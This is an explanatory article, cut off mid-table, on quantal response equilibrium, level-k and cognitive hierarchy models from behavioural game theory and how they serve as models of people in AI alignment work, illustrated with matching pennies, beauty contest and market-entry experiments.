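# Quantal response and level-k reasoning as models of people in human-AI interaction

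## What does a model of a person and an AI have to assume about the person?

Quantal response equilibrium and level-k reasoning describe how people choose when the result also depends on someone else's choice. Both come from behavioural game theory, a branch of economics that bases its models on experiments rather than on an ideal of rational play. Quantal response equilibrium describes people who make mistakes, but make them less often when they would lose more. Level-k reasoning describes people who think only a step or two ahead about others. Economists developed both in the 1990s, largely to explain laboratory behaviour that standard game theory did not predict correctly.

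AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems act as people intend. To show that an AI will help a person or learn what the person wants, they have to describe how the person behaves, and they often assume the person reasons perfectly. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) still treats whether anyone can predict the outcome of games that mix people and AI agents as an open question.

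### The basic terms

In game theory, a game is any situation in which several players choose and their combined choices determine the outcome. In a penalty kick, for example, the kicker and the goalkeeper each pick a side, and the two picks largely decide whether the ball goes in. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, such as 1 to the kicker for a goal and 0 for a save. Kickers who always shoot left become predictable, so good kickers vary their shots. Choosing a side at random, with a 60% chance of left, is a mixed strategy. The goalkeeper's belief is the probability she assigns to each side, and her best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given that belief. If she thinks left is more likely, diving left is her best response, even if her belief is wrong.

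A solution concept is a rule for predicting behaviour in a game. The standard one is Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which everyone best-responds to what the others actually do. Everyone driving on the right is a Nash equilibrium because nobody gains by switching alone. Everyone driving on the left is also one, so the definition alone doesn't determine which to expect.

In a Stackelberg model, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it and responds. For example, a shop posts a price, and a customer reads it and decides how much to buy. This framework suits AI products well because a company makes a commitment when it fixes a model's weights and releases it. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) models alignment this way. Several AI providers, each with its own interests, commit to rules for conversing with a user, who knows all the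 rules and best-responds. In one example, a doctor consults several medical AIs, each inclined to favour a different manufacturer's drugs.

### Two assumptions inside Nash equilibrium

Nash equilibrium assumes that people maximise their expected payoff given their beliefs, and that their beliefs about what others will do are correct. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) likewise defines equilibrium as a state in which players are rational and accurately predict each other's strategies.

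The claims that a person maximises and that her beliefs are correct can fail separately. A goalkeeper who misjudges the kicker and dives accordingly is maximising on a false belief. If she reads the kicker perfectly and still dives the wrong way, her belief is correct but she fails to maximise. A Stackelberg model assumes that the follower can see the leader's strategy. When the strategy is a posted price, the model needs to assume only that the follower maximises. When the leader is a deployed language model, seeing its strategy means knowing how it would continue any conversation, so the model also makes a strong assumption that the person's beliefs are correct.

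(There is a further condition, which Zhao and colleagues point out: in a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently of one another.)

### A game that people do not play as predicted

In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) ran a simple version of matching pennies that shows the problem. One player picks a row and the other picks a column, without seeing each other's choice. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's, in cents.

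| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the row player picks Top, the column player wants Right. The row player then wants Bottom, the column player then wants Left, and the row player then wants Top again. So any Nash equilibrium must be mixed, and a player will mix only when both of their actions have the same expected payoff.

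Let q be the probability of Left. Top pays the row player 320q + 40(1 − q) on average, and Bottom pays 40q + 80(1 − q). These are equal when q = 1/8, or 12.5 percent. Let p be the probability of Top. Left pays the column player 40p + 80(1 − p) on average, and Right pays 80p + 40(1 − p). These are equal when p = 1/2. The Nash prediction is Top half the time and Left one time in eight.

Oddly, the row player's prize of 320 in the Top-Left cell enters only the equation that fixes the *column* player's behaviour. If this prize is x, with x above 40, then in equilibrium the column player chooses Left with probability q = 40/x and the row player chooses Top with probability p = 1/2. Nash equilibrium therefore predicts that raising the row player's prize will not change how the row player plays.

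Goeree and Holt tested three values of x with 50 economics undergraduates at the University of Virginia, 25 in each role. The students played each game once, for cash.

| Prize x | Top, Nash | Top, observed | Left, Nash | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 90.9% | 80% |

Row players went for the large prize and passed up the small one, as someone unfamiliar with Nash equilibrium would guess. Goeree and Holt conclude that the mixed-strategy prediction "seems to work only by coincidence, when the payoffs are symmetric".

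The column players look much better, and it is tempting to say that Nash equilibrium describes half of the people in the experiment. The arithmetic points elsewhere. With 96 percent of opponents on Top, Right was worth 78.4 cents to a column player and Left only 41.6, so the four people who chose Left gave up nearly 37 cents each in expectation. They were not best-responding to what the others did. The row players, whose behaviour is furthest from the prediction, mostly were: with 16 percent of opponents on Left, Top paid 84.8 cents and Bottom 73.6, and 24 of the 25 took Top. (This is a close call. Had one of those four column players gone Right, Bottom would have been the better choice.)

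Attitudes to risk cannot explain why the equilibrium prediction fails for the row players. The column player can earn only 40 or 80 cents, so she is indifferent when the probability of Top is one half, whatever her attitude to risk. But the prediction of 12.5 percent for Left assumes that the row player is risk neutral, and fairly mild risk aversion would raise it to the observed 16 percent.

Nash equilibrium can fail to predict people's choices even when a game requires no randomising, as in the traveler's dilemma, another of Goeree and Holt's games. Two players each name a whole number from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower number, and the player who named the higher one also pays a penalty to the other. Each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to name 180, whatever the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 180, close to 80 percent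 of subjects named 180. With a penalty of 5, roughly the same share named 300. Nash equilibrium can therefore predict people's choices very well, but the theory provides no way to tell when it will fail.

### Which assumption fails?

Choices alone often cannot show whether people choose noisily or hold noisy beliefs. *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* (Friedman and Ward, 2019) shows that, in matching-pennies games of the same shape as the one above, two explanations fit exactly the same sets of choice frequencies. Either people hold correct beliefs and choose noisily, or they always choose the best action given beliefs that are noisy but correct at the median. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to ask people what they believe.

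Friedman and Ward had subjects state a belief about their opponent and then choose, five times for each of six games, with no feedback in between and with payment for accuracy. The results contradicted the assumptions that people best-respond to their beliefs and that those beliefs are accurate. Subjects in the row role best-responded to their stated beliefs 64 percent of the time and those in the column role 85 percent, compared with 50 percent for random choice. A subject's stated beliefs about the same game spanned 23 percentage points on average. Beliefs were also biased, although they moved in the right direction when the payoffs changed. When Friedman and Ward removed each source of noise from a statistical model, noise in beliefs and noise in choices mattered about equally.

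An earlier experiment used harder games, with three actions per player. Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker, in *Stated beliefs and play in normal-form games*, found that subjects failed to best-respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of 14 games. Their stated beliefs also showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions did. This is a reason to be a little wary of asking people for their beliefs, because the question may make them think in ways they otherwise would not. Friedman and Ward saw a similar effect, in that being asked changed how their row players played.

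*Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) contrasts two behavioural models. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) keeps the assumption of correct beliefs and drops exact maximisation, while cognitive hierarchy (CH), a close relative of level-k, does the reverse. In both CH and level-k, people best-respond to opponents they take to be less sophisticated than themselves. Hybrids such as quantal level-k drop both assumptions. Either QRE or level-k can explain why so many people choose Top, since passing up a chance at 320 cents looks like an expensive mistake, and Top is also the best reply to an opponent who picks at random.

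### Where the assumption enters an alignment model

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) lists three tasks that require a model of human behaviour: understanding what people prefer, predicting what they will do, and collaborating with them. All three recur across alignment research, and a wrong assumption about the person causes different problems in each.

The simplest use of such a model is to predict what the person will do. An AI in the column role that assumes Nash play would expect the person to choose Top half the time, but Goeree and Holt's students chose it 96% of the time.

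Suppose the AI commits to a policy of playing Left 13 percent of the time, and the person can see this commitment. The person then earns 76.4 cents on average from Top and 74.8 from Bottom. A best-responding person always chooses Top, and the AI earns 74.8 cents on average, compared with 60 in the Nash equilibrium. But if the person barely notices the 1.6-cent difference and chooses Top only half the time, the AI earns only 60. Stackelberg solutions often have this problem. The leader's best commitment is close to the point where the follower is indifferent, because the leader concedes least there, but that is also where a real person's choice is hardest to predict. Some results also hold under a different assumption about the person. Collina and colleagues, for example, also prove a guarantee for a user who reports her estimates truthfully and makes her final choice by quantal response.

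Much alignment theory uses the assistance game, in which the AI shares the person's payoff but does not know what it is. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the person acts on a private preference, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. Assumptions about human rationality matter at least as much here as in games where the players compete. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines a solution as a team strategy, a policy for the human and a policy for the robot that together earn the most. Because the two share a payoff, the best team strategy is automatically a Nash equilibrium, but it demands a lot of the person. The person's best action depends on what the robot currently believes, so the person has to act partly to inform it. The outcome of the off-switch game, a small model of whether an AI lets a person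 shut it down, also depends on how reliably that person chooses.

The last use is inference, working backwards from choices to goals. This needs a rule for how likely each choice would be under each possible goal, and that rule is the model of the person. The usual one in AI research is the Boltzmann-rational human, who picks options with probability proportional to the exponential of their scaled payoff, where the scale sets how sharply the person responds to payoff differences. This is the most common form of quantal response under another name. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists extensions of the model from ordinary actions to comparisons between options, stated reward functions, and spoken or written language.

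In matching pennies, an observer who assumes Nash equilibrium can misjudge the players' payoffs. Suppose the observer knows every payoff except x, the row player's prize. In equilibrium the row player chooses Top half the time whatever x is, so the observer learns nothing about x from the row player's choices. In the experiment, those choices were the clearest evidence about x, with the share of Top rising from 8 to 96 percent as the prize rose. The observer has to rely instead on the column players, who in equilibrium choose Left with probability q = 40/x. They chose Left 16 percent of the time, from which the observer would infer a prize of 250 cents when the true one was 320. This kind of mismatch between an AI's model of a person and the actual person is called misspecification.

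Replacing a perfect maximiser with a Boltzmann-rational human changes how the model turns expected payoffs into choices, but the modeller must still specify what the person thinks the other players will do, because the expected payoffs in a game depend on it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) is unusually explicit about these beliefs. Its proposed robot separately estimates what each person expects of the others, partly from social norms, and models the person's behaviour as a mixture of habit and Boltzmann choice given those expectations. The robot does not assume that people's beliefs are accurate enough to produce an equilibrium of any kind, Nash or quantal.

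## How does quantal response equilibrium work?

Psychologists once asked people which of two lights was brighter, or which of two sounds was louder. They were seldom wrong when the difference was large, and came close to guessing when it was small. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) assumes that players judge payoffs the same way, with only a rough sense of what each action is worth.

### The logit rule

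Suppose a player has two actions with expected payoffs π₁ and π₂. She perceives each with a random error, so she compares π₁ + ε₁/λ with π₂ + ε₂/λ and takes whichever looks larger. The precision λ sets how much the errors matter: the larger it is, the smaller they are. She picks action 1 when

ε₂ − ε₁ < λ(π₁ − π₂).

How often that happens depends on the distribution of the errors. If they are independent draws from the same extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then their difference follows the logistic distribution, and

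P(action 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(π₁ − π₂))) = exp(λπ₁) / (exp(λπ₁) + exp(λπ₂)).

With more than two actions, the denominator has one such term for each action. This is the logit rule, which a Boltzmann-rational human follows. AI papers often write β for λ, and some use β for 1/λ. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, note that economists had long used the logit rule for individual decisions such as which route to take to work. Normally distributed errors give a similar curve called probit.

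With payoffs in cents and λ = 0.05, a player choosing between two actions picks the better one 62 percent of the time if it is better by 10 cents, 92 percent if by 50 cents, and 99 percent if by a dollar. At λ = 0 she chooses at random, and as λ goes to infinity, her probability of picking the better action approaches 100 percent.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) point out in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that the error term ε can stand for a player's mistakes, but equally for things the player cares about that the modeller left out.

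The same formula also comes out of a story in which nobody misperceives anything. Let the player choose probabilities p₁, p₂, … to maximise

Σ pⱼπⱼ + (1/λ)H, where H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ.

H is the entropy of her choices, which is highest when she chooses every action with equal probability. When her expected payoff plus H/λ is at its maximum, πⱼ − (ln pⱼ + 1)/λ is the same for every action, so pⱼ is proportional to exp(λπⱼ). The logit rule therefore also describes someone who maximises her payoff plus a bonus for being unpredictable. Machine-learning researchers usually meet the rule in this form, because many reinforcement learning methods add an entropy bonus to the reward.

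### From a choice rule to an equilibrium

The logit rule takes expected payoffs as given, but in a game they depend on what the other players do, and the other players are noisy too. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) account for this by defining a QRE as a set of mixed strategies in which each player's strategy is her quantal response to the strategies the others actually use. A QRE is therefore a fixed point, meaning that applying everyone's choice rule to these strategies gives the same strategies back.

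Quantal responses change smoothly with beliefs, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point, which means at least one quantal response equilibrium (QRE) always exists. As λ goes to infinity, logit QRE approaches Nash equilibrium. Like Nash equilibrium, QRE assumes that players randomise independently. A recent variant called correlated QRE drops this assumption.

Take the 320-cent version of matching pennies from Goeree and Holt's experiment. Let p be the probability of Top and q the probability of Left. Top pays the row player 320q − 40 cents more than Bottom on average, and Left pays the column player 40 − 80p cents more than Right. A logit QRE has to satisfy both of these equations:

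p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(320q − 40)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(40 − 80p)))

Letting the players respond to each other in turn does not reach the equilibrium at λ = 0.05, because their choices cycle. If the column player picks Left 50 percent of the time, the row player picks Top 99.8 percent of the time. The column player then picks Left 12 percent of the time, so the row player picks Top 48 percent of the time. This brings Left back to 52 percent, and the cycle repeats.

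A better method is to guess a value of p, compute the q it leads to, and then compute the p that this q produces. A guess of 0.80 gives back 0.85, so it is too low, while a guess of 0.84 gives back 0.78, so it is too high. A guess of 0.818 gives back the same value, with q = 0.219. This game has only one such point because raising the guess always lowers the result.

| λ (payoffs in cents) | Top | Left |
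|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 74% | 45% |
| 0.03 | 85% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 82% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 15% |
| 1 | 52% | 12.5% |
| infinity (Nash) | 50% | 12.5% |
| *Observed* | *96%* | *16%* |

The probability of Top rises and then falls as precision grows. When the column player chooses almost at random, she plays Left often enough to make Top very attractive. As precision grows further, she plays Left less often, and Top becomes less attractive.

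QRE explains why row players favor Top, the choice with the big prize, which Nash equilibrium could not, but it does not explain how strongly they favor it. With one λ for both players, the predicted share choosing Top never exceeds about 85 percent. The λ that matches the column players' 16 percent, about 0.09, predicts only 73 percent for Top. With 25 people in each role, chance could explain some of this gap, but the gap in the 44-cent version is harder to attribute to chance. There QRE correctly predicts that Top becomes unpopular, but no shared λ puts it below about 35 percent, and only 2 of the 25 row players chose it.

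### The choice rule without the equilibrium

Quantal response is a rule for how one person makes choices. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) adds the assumption that everyone has correct beliefs about how everyone else chooses, including the noise in their choices.

With λ fixed at 0.05, the row player picks Top 99.8 percent of the time if she thinks Left has a 50 percent chance. If she expects Left at its Nash frequency of 12.5 percent, she picks Top half the time. In QRE, where she correctly expects 22 percent, she picks Top 82 percent of the time. One therefore can't predict much about a person's choice in a game from her precision, λ, without also knowing her beliefs. AI papers that assume a Boltzmann-rational human usually adopt only the choice rule. This is harmless when the person is choosing alone, but it leaves her beliefs unspecified when she is responding to an AI.

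(If she can see the AI's policy and understands it, the choice rule is enough. Against an AI committed to 13 percent Left, a row player with λ = 0.05 picks Top 52 percent of the time.)

The equilibrium part can shift a prediction a long way, as well as blur it. Goeree and colleagues describe a pricing game, run by Capra and colleagues, in which two sellers each chose a price between 60 and 160. The cheaper seller sold one unit. The other had to match the lower price and sold a fraction of a unit, 0.2 in one treatment and 0.8 in the other. Undercutting a rival always pays a little, so the Nash price is 60 in both treatments. Actual prices averaged a little under 70 in the 0.2 treatment and 121 in the 0.8 treatment.

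Logit QRE predicted averages of 78 and 128. When sellers lose little by being undercut, they err upwards, which reduces what their rivals lose by setting a high price, so the rivals err upwards too. The λ used for these predictions came from an earlier experiment with a different game and was not tuned to these prices, which makes this better evidence for QRE than most of the close fits in the literature.

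### More than one equilibrium

A game can have more than one QRE, just as it can have more than one Nash equilibrium. Suppose two partners each choose high or low effort. Compared with low effort, high effort lowers a partner's payoff by 0.4 but adds 1 if the other partner also chooses high. If the other partner does so with probability p, high effort changes her expected payoff by p − 0.4. In the game's three Nash equilibria, both partners choose high effort, both choose low effort, or each chooses high effort with probability 0.4.

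At λ = 10 there are three symmetric QRE, in which each partner chooses high effort 2, 33 or nearly 100 percent of the time. At λ = 2 there is only one, at 60 percent. The usual way to choose among several equilibria is to start at λ = 0, where everyone chooses at random, and follow the solution as λ rises, along a path called the principal branch. In this game, the probability of high effort on that branch rises from 50 percent at λ = 0 to 60 percent at λ = 2, 87 percent at λ = 4 and nearly 100 percent at λ = 10. If the extra cost of high effort is 0.6 instead of 0.4, the branch leads to low effort, even though both partners would still be better off if both chose high effort.

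Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) follow this convention in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*. They note that in two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, the branch ends at the risk-dominant one. In a symmetric game like this, playing that equilibrium's action is the better choice against an opponent who tosses a coin. This is a sensible default for strangers, but it doesn't account for partners who have talked beforehand or share a habit, and who may well play the other equilibrium.

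### When the stakes change

Adding a dollar to every payoff leaves logit QRE unchanged, because choice probabilities depend only on payoff differences. Multiplying the payoffs does change it. In matching pennies, if both players' payoffs are ten times as large and λ stays at 0.05, the equilibrium is the same as if λ had risen to 0.5 at the original payoffs. The probability of Top falls from 82 to 55 percent and that of Left from 22 to 13 percent, close to the Nash equilibrium.

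Wright and Leyton-Brown see a problem in principle with the model. Utility has no natural unit, so two equally good descriptions of the same preferences can give different predictions. They answer that the model still makes sense if people play differently when more is at stake.

They may, but probably not by as much as the logit rule implies. In the centipede game, two players take turns either to take the larger share of a pot or to pass. Each pass doubles the amounts and switches which player would get the larger one. In McKelvey and Palfrey's four-stage experiment of 1992, the last player could take $3.20 or pass and receive $1.60, and only 75 percent took. At λ = 0.05 the logit rule would put that above 99.9 percent. (Generosity may have played a part, since passing raised the other player's payoff from 80 cents to $6.40.)

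One fix is to make choices depend on the ratio of payoffs. In the Luce power rule, the probability of an action is proportional to its expected payoff raised to the power λ, so multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the prediction. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) cites an experiment by Laury and Holt that supports this version, in which choices became no less variable when the stakes rose from several dollars to several hundred. However, payoffs have to be positive, and adding a dollar to all of them now changes the prediction.

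In the centipede game, the best-fitting power rule predicts that 16, 27, 37 and 69 percent of players take at the four successive stages. The observed shares were 7, 38, 64 and 75 percent. The rule correctly predicts that the share rises at each stage, but its predictions for the two middle stages are too low by 11 and 27 percentage points.

### Can QRE fail a test?

Haile and colleagues raised the more basic objection that QRE "can rationalize any distribution of behavior in any normal form game" if the modeller can choose the error distribution freely. So a good fit in a single game shows nothing by itself, however many people played it.

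A one-person example from Goeree and colleagues shows how errors that average zero can still lead a player to choose the worse option most of the time. One option is worth 1 and the other is worth 2. The player perceives the better option exactly, but her error on the worse one is +2 nine times in ten and −18 the tenth time, so she picks the worse option 90 percent of the time. Haile and colleagues proved that a construction of this kind works with any finite number of players and actions, even if the errors must be independent across actions or must share the same distribution, but not if both are required. They also showed that, under such loose assumptions, someone trying to infer goals from behaviour can learn nothing about the payoffs from play in one game.

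In practice, researchers don't fit errors like these. They nearly always assume independent errors from one distribution, usually the logit, and data can then contradict the model's predictions, as Goeree and Holt's did. But those predictions depend heavily on a distribution chosen for convenience, so Goeree and colleagues replaced it with four conditions on behaviour: every action has some chance of being chosen, probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, an action becomes more likely when its own payoff rises, and better actions are more likely than worse ones. They call any equilibrium that meets these conditions a regular QRE.

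In the 320-cent game, the conditions require the frequency of Top to be at least 50 percent and that of Left to be between 12.5 and 50 percent. Less than a fifth of all possible combinations meet these requirements, and the observed frequencies of 96 and 16 percent do. In matching pennies games of this form, the conditions also imply that a bigger prize for the row player makes Top more common and Left less common, whatever the error distribution, and both changes occurred. QRE is less restrictive in other games, such as a prisoner's dilemma, where QRE with independent, identically distributed errors can accommodate any rate of cooperation below one half.

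The condition that better actions are more likely is also open to question. Suppose three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the player knows the values of the last two well but has only a vague idea of the first. She'll sometimes overrate the first option badly enough to pick it, but she'll hardly ever pick the second, because she can see that the third is better. Goeree and colleagues discuss cases like this but knew of no systematic evidence that people behave that way.

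Haile and colleagues proposed a stricter test that holds the error distribution fixed across games with different payoffs. With two actions, the share of people choosing an action must then rise whenever its expected advantage over the other rises. Goeree and Holt's three games allow a rough check, using the opponents' actual choices to compute each advantage.

| Prize | Row's gain from Top | Chose Top | Column's gain from Left | Chose Left |
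|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 cents | −4.8 cents | 8% | +33.6 cents | 80% |
| 80 cents | −1.6 cents | 48% | +1.6 cents | 48% |
| 320 cents | +11.2 cents | 96% | −36.8 cents | 16% |

Players in both roles pass the test. But the row players went from 8 to 96 percent over a range of 16 cents, while the column players went from 16 to 80 percent over a range of 70 cents. A single logit curve cannot fit both. One can give the row players a much higher λ, but there is no obvious reason why people in one role should be so much more careful than people in the other.

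Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, turned the comparison into a formal statistical test that also covers games with more than two actions and requires no particular error distribution. Using subjects' choices in a series of matching pennies games, they soundly rejected QRE for the pooled data, but for more than half of the subjects tested individually, they could not reject it. They read this as a sign that people differ a good deal. That seems right, though one person's choices are also a smaller sample and so less likely to reveal a violation.

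### Adding risk aversion

The test by Melo and colleagues assumes that people care only about average winnings. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) dropped that assumption in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* and found that QRE with risk aversion explained behaviour very well across a variety of matching pennies games. Their estimates of risk aversion were stable across games and close to estimates from auctions and lottery choices. That agreement is more persuasive than the good fit, since an extra parameter always improves a fit.

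Risk aversion doesn't help the model fit the 320-cent game, though, because it makes a large uncertain prize count for less, so row players become less likely to choose Top. If utility is the square root of money, the highest share of Top choices the model can predict falls from 85 percent to about 75 percent.

Computer scientists have also combined risk aversion with QRE to make equilibria easier to compute. Nash equilibria can be intractable to compute even with two players. QRE can be too, and the amount of noise needed to make it tractable depends on the number of actions and the size of the payoffs. *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2025) shows that a class of risk-averse QRE is tractable in every finite game. Whether an equilibrium belongs to this class depends only on how risk-averse and how noisy the players are.

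Their model of risk aversion gives each player an imaginary adversary. The adversary shifts the opponents' probabilities against her but incurs a penalty for moving them far from their true values. The more risk-averse she is, the smaller the penalty. She then chooses her mix of actions with a bonus for randomness, as in the entropy version of the logit rule. The game's payoffs appear only in the contest between each player and her own adversary. Apart from the penalty and the bonus, that contest is zero-sum, which makes it easier to solve. The real players affect one another only through the penalty, which does not depend on the payoffs. With enough noise, simple learning algorithms that each player runs separately converge to an equilibrium.

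Mazumdar and colleagues also report that the tractable class can reproduce people's average play to within 1 percent in 13 two-player games. A close fit isn't surprising, because they chose risk and noise levels separately for each player in each game, and each two-action game has only two frequencies to match. But they did find that the levels needed to match people's play lie inside the tractable range.

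### Relaxing the beliefs

All of these versions keep the Nash equilibrium assumption that players know how the others behave, but the row players in the 320-cent game may not have known. The column players' choices imply a λ of about 0.045. A row player with the same λ would pick Top 96 percent of the time if she believed the chance of Left was 35 percent, when it was actually 16 percent. A wrong belief could therefore explain the row players' choices without assuming they were more careful than the column players, but QRE rules out wrong beliefs by definition.

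Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed a looser concept, M equilibrium, that allows players to hold wrong beliefs. It requires only that players choose an action more often the better they believe it is, and that their beliefs imply the correct ranking of the actions. A belief of 35 percent instead of 16 is allowed, because Top is the better action either way. M equilibrium has no λ and predicts a region instead of a point. In this game the region is the same rectangle that regular QRE allows, but under M equilibrium the row player can be quite wrong about how often her opponent plays Left.

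## How do level-k and cognitive hierarchy models work?

Level-k reasoning and cognitive hierarchy (CH) explain where wrong beliefs about other players come from. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) rules out such beliefs, and M equilibrium permits them but doesn't explain their source. In both level-k and CH, a person starts from a crude guess about how people act when they aren't thinking about anyone else, works out the best response to that guess, may then work out the best response to that response, and stops.

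### Guessing two-thirds of the average

The standard illustration is the beauty contest game. Its name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces other readers will find prettiest. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average can't exceed 100, so a guess above 67 makes no sense. If everyone sees that, a guess above 44 makes no sense either, and so on down to zero, the only Nash equilibrium.

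In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people and a prize of about $13. Nobody chose zero in the first round, and the average choice was 37.

Level-k accounts for this by sorting people into levels. A level-0 player does not reason about the others at all. The usual assumption is that she picks at random, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player thinks everyone else is level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player thinks everyone else is level 1 and guesses 22, and a level-3 player guesses 15. (The exact best responses are slightly lower, because a player's own guess counts towards the average. In a group of 16, level 1 should guess 32.6.)

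Almost half of Nagel's subjects chose numbers close to the level-1 or level-2 guess, few chose numbers between the two, and at most a tenth went to level 3 or beyond. Subjects had little reason to go past level 2, since the best guess in these sessions would have been about 25.

Changing the multiplier gives a better test. With one-half instead of two-thirds, level-1 and level-2 players should guess 25 and 12.5, and the median guess was 17. With four-thirds, level-1 players should guess 67, and the median was 66. This also supports 50 as the starting point, because a player who started from 100 would guess 100, the upper limit.

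Stahl and Wilson proposed a similar scheme in 1994 for games laid out as payoff tables, and Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta extended it in 2001. In the version that Wright and Leyton-Brown define, every player is at level 0, 1 or 2. Players at levels 1 and 2 sometimes mistakenly choose an action other than their best response, no matter how much this lowers their payoff, and no player takes other players' mistakes into account.

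### Believing in a mixture

A level-5 player in this model thinks that everyone else is at level 4, which is an odd thing for a careful thinker to believe. Camerer and colleagues point out that such beliefs move further from the truth as the level rises. In their CH model, a level-k player instead believes that the others are spread over all the levels below hers. She knows the relative sizes of those groups and is wrong only in thinking that nobody reasons as far as she does. If f(h) is the true share of people at level h, she believes the share is

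f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)).

Camerer and colleagues assume that people's levels follow a Poisson distribution, so they only have to estimate the average level, τ, rather than the share of people at every level. The share at level k is f(k) = e^(−τ)τ^k/k!, which is τ/k times the share at level k−1. High levels are therefore rare, which makes sense if each extra step of reasoning puts more strain on working memory.

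At τ = 1.5, the default they suggest, 22 percent of people are level 0 and 33 percent are level 1. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at one of these two levels, in the same ratio, so she believes that 40 percent are level 0 and 60 percent are level 1. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7.

| Level | Share of people (τ = 1.5) | Guess, level-k | Guess, CH |
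|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The average guess in this population is 33.5, a little below what Nagel observed, and the winning target is 22.3. Further thought brings a player's guess closer to that target under CH, but under level-k it pushes the guess below the target, so a level-4 player would usually lose to a level-2 player.

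The difference matters more in a market-entry game. Many firms decide at the same moment whether to enter a market with room for a fraction d of them. An entrant earns 1 if there is room and 0 if there isn't, and staying out pays 0.5. Entry in experiments rises steadily with d and comes close to equilibrium, although nobody can coordinate. ("To a psychologist, it looks like magic", Daniel Kahneman wrote.)

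A level-1 firm enters whenever d is above one half. A level-2 firm expects everyone to follow this rule, so it does the opposite, and a level-3 firm does the opposite of a level-2 firm. Average entry across these levels jumps once, at one half, instead of rising steadily with d. In CH at τ = 1.5, a level-2 firm still expects some firms to toss a coin, so it enters when d is between 0.2 and 0.5 or above 0.8. Choices like these make average entry rise more steadily, and they also produce too much entry when d is small, as in the experiments.

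Both models fail in the two-person beauty contest. With only two players the lower number always wins, so anyone who best-responds should choose zero. At τ = 1.5, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts that 78 percent of people will do so. Camerer and colleagues report more zeros in two-person games than in three-person ones, but far fewer than predicted. Some people who look like level 1 in a large group may be multiplying 50 by two-thirds without checking that this is a best response.

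The Poisson shape is also only an assumption. Camerer and colleagues found that letting the share at each level vary freely improved the fit by less than 1 percent in four of five data sets. Xu, Cheng and Chen (2023), in *Improving Quantal Cognitive Hierarchy Model Through Iterative Population Learning*, learned the shares from the choices of people who played a number-picking game 49 times. They came almost 50 percent closer to the observed distribution than with Poisson shares. Some of that gain is expected, since their method estimates the levels from the same players it describes.

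### One prediction per game

In both models, the modeller starts at level 0 and works upwards instead of solving for a fixed point, so every game has exactly one prediction, even a game with several equilibria. In the earlier example of two partners, high effort lowers a partner's payoff by 0.4 and raises it by 1 if the other partner also makes high effort. A level-1 partner expects the other to make high effort half the time, so she chooses high effort, as do partners at every higher level.

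The same reasoning explains why larger groups coordinate less well. Suppose a risky action pays 1 if everyone takes it and 0 otherwise, while a safe action always pays 0.4. A level-1 player assumes that each of the others chooses by coin toss. With one other player, the risky action pays 0.5 on average, so she takes it. With two, it pays 0.25 on average, so she plays safe. In experiments, larger groups do end up at the safe outcome more often.

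In matching pennies with a prize of 320 cents, a level-1 row player expects Left half the time. She picks Top because it pays 180 cents on average, while Bottom pays 60. A level-1 column player expects Top half the time and earns 60 cents on average either way, so she may as well choose at random. A level-2 row player expects that random choice and also picks Top, while a level-2 column player expects Top and picks Right. Both level-2 choices match the direction of the data.

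At level 3 the models part. Under level-k, a level-3 row player expects Right for certain and switches to Bottom. Under CH with τ = 1.5, she still gives Left a 34 percent chance, well above the 12.5 percent that makes Top worthwhile, and stays with Top. So do all higher levels. Applying the default τ to all three of Goeree and Holt's games, without fitting anything to their data, gives these predictions:

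| Prize | Top, CH | Top, observed | Left, CH | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 cents | 11% | 8% | 72% | 80% |
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
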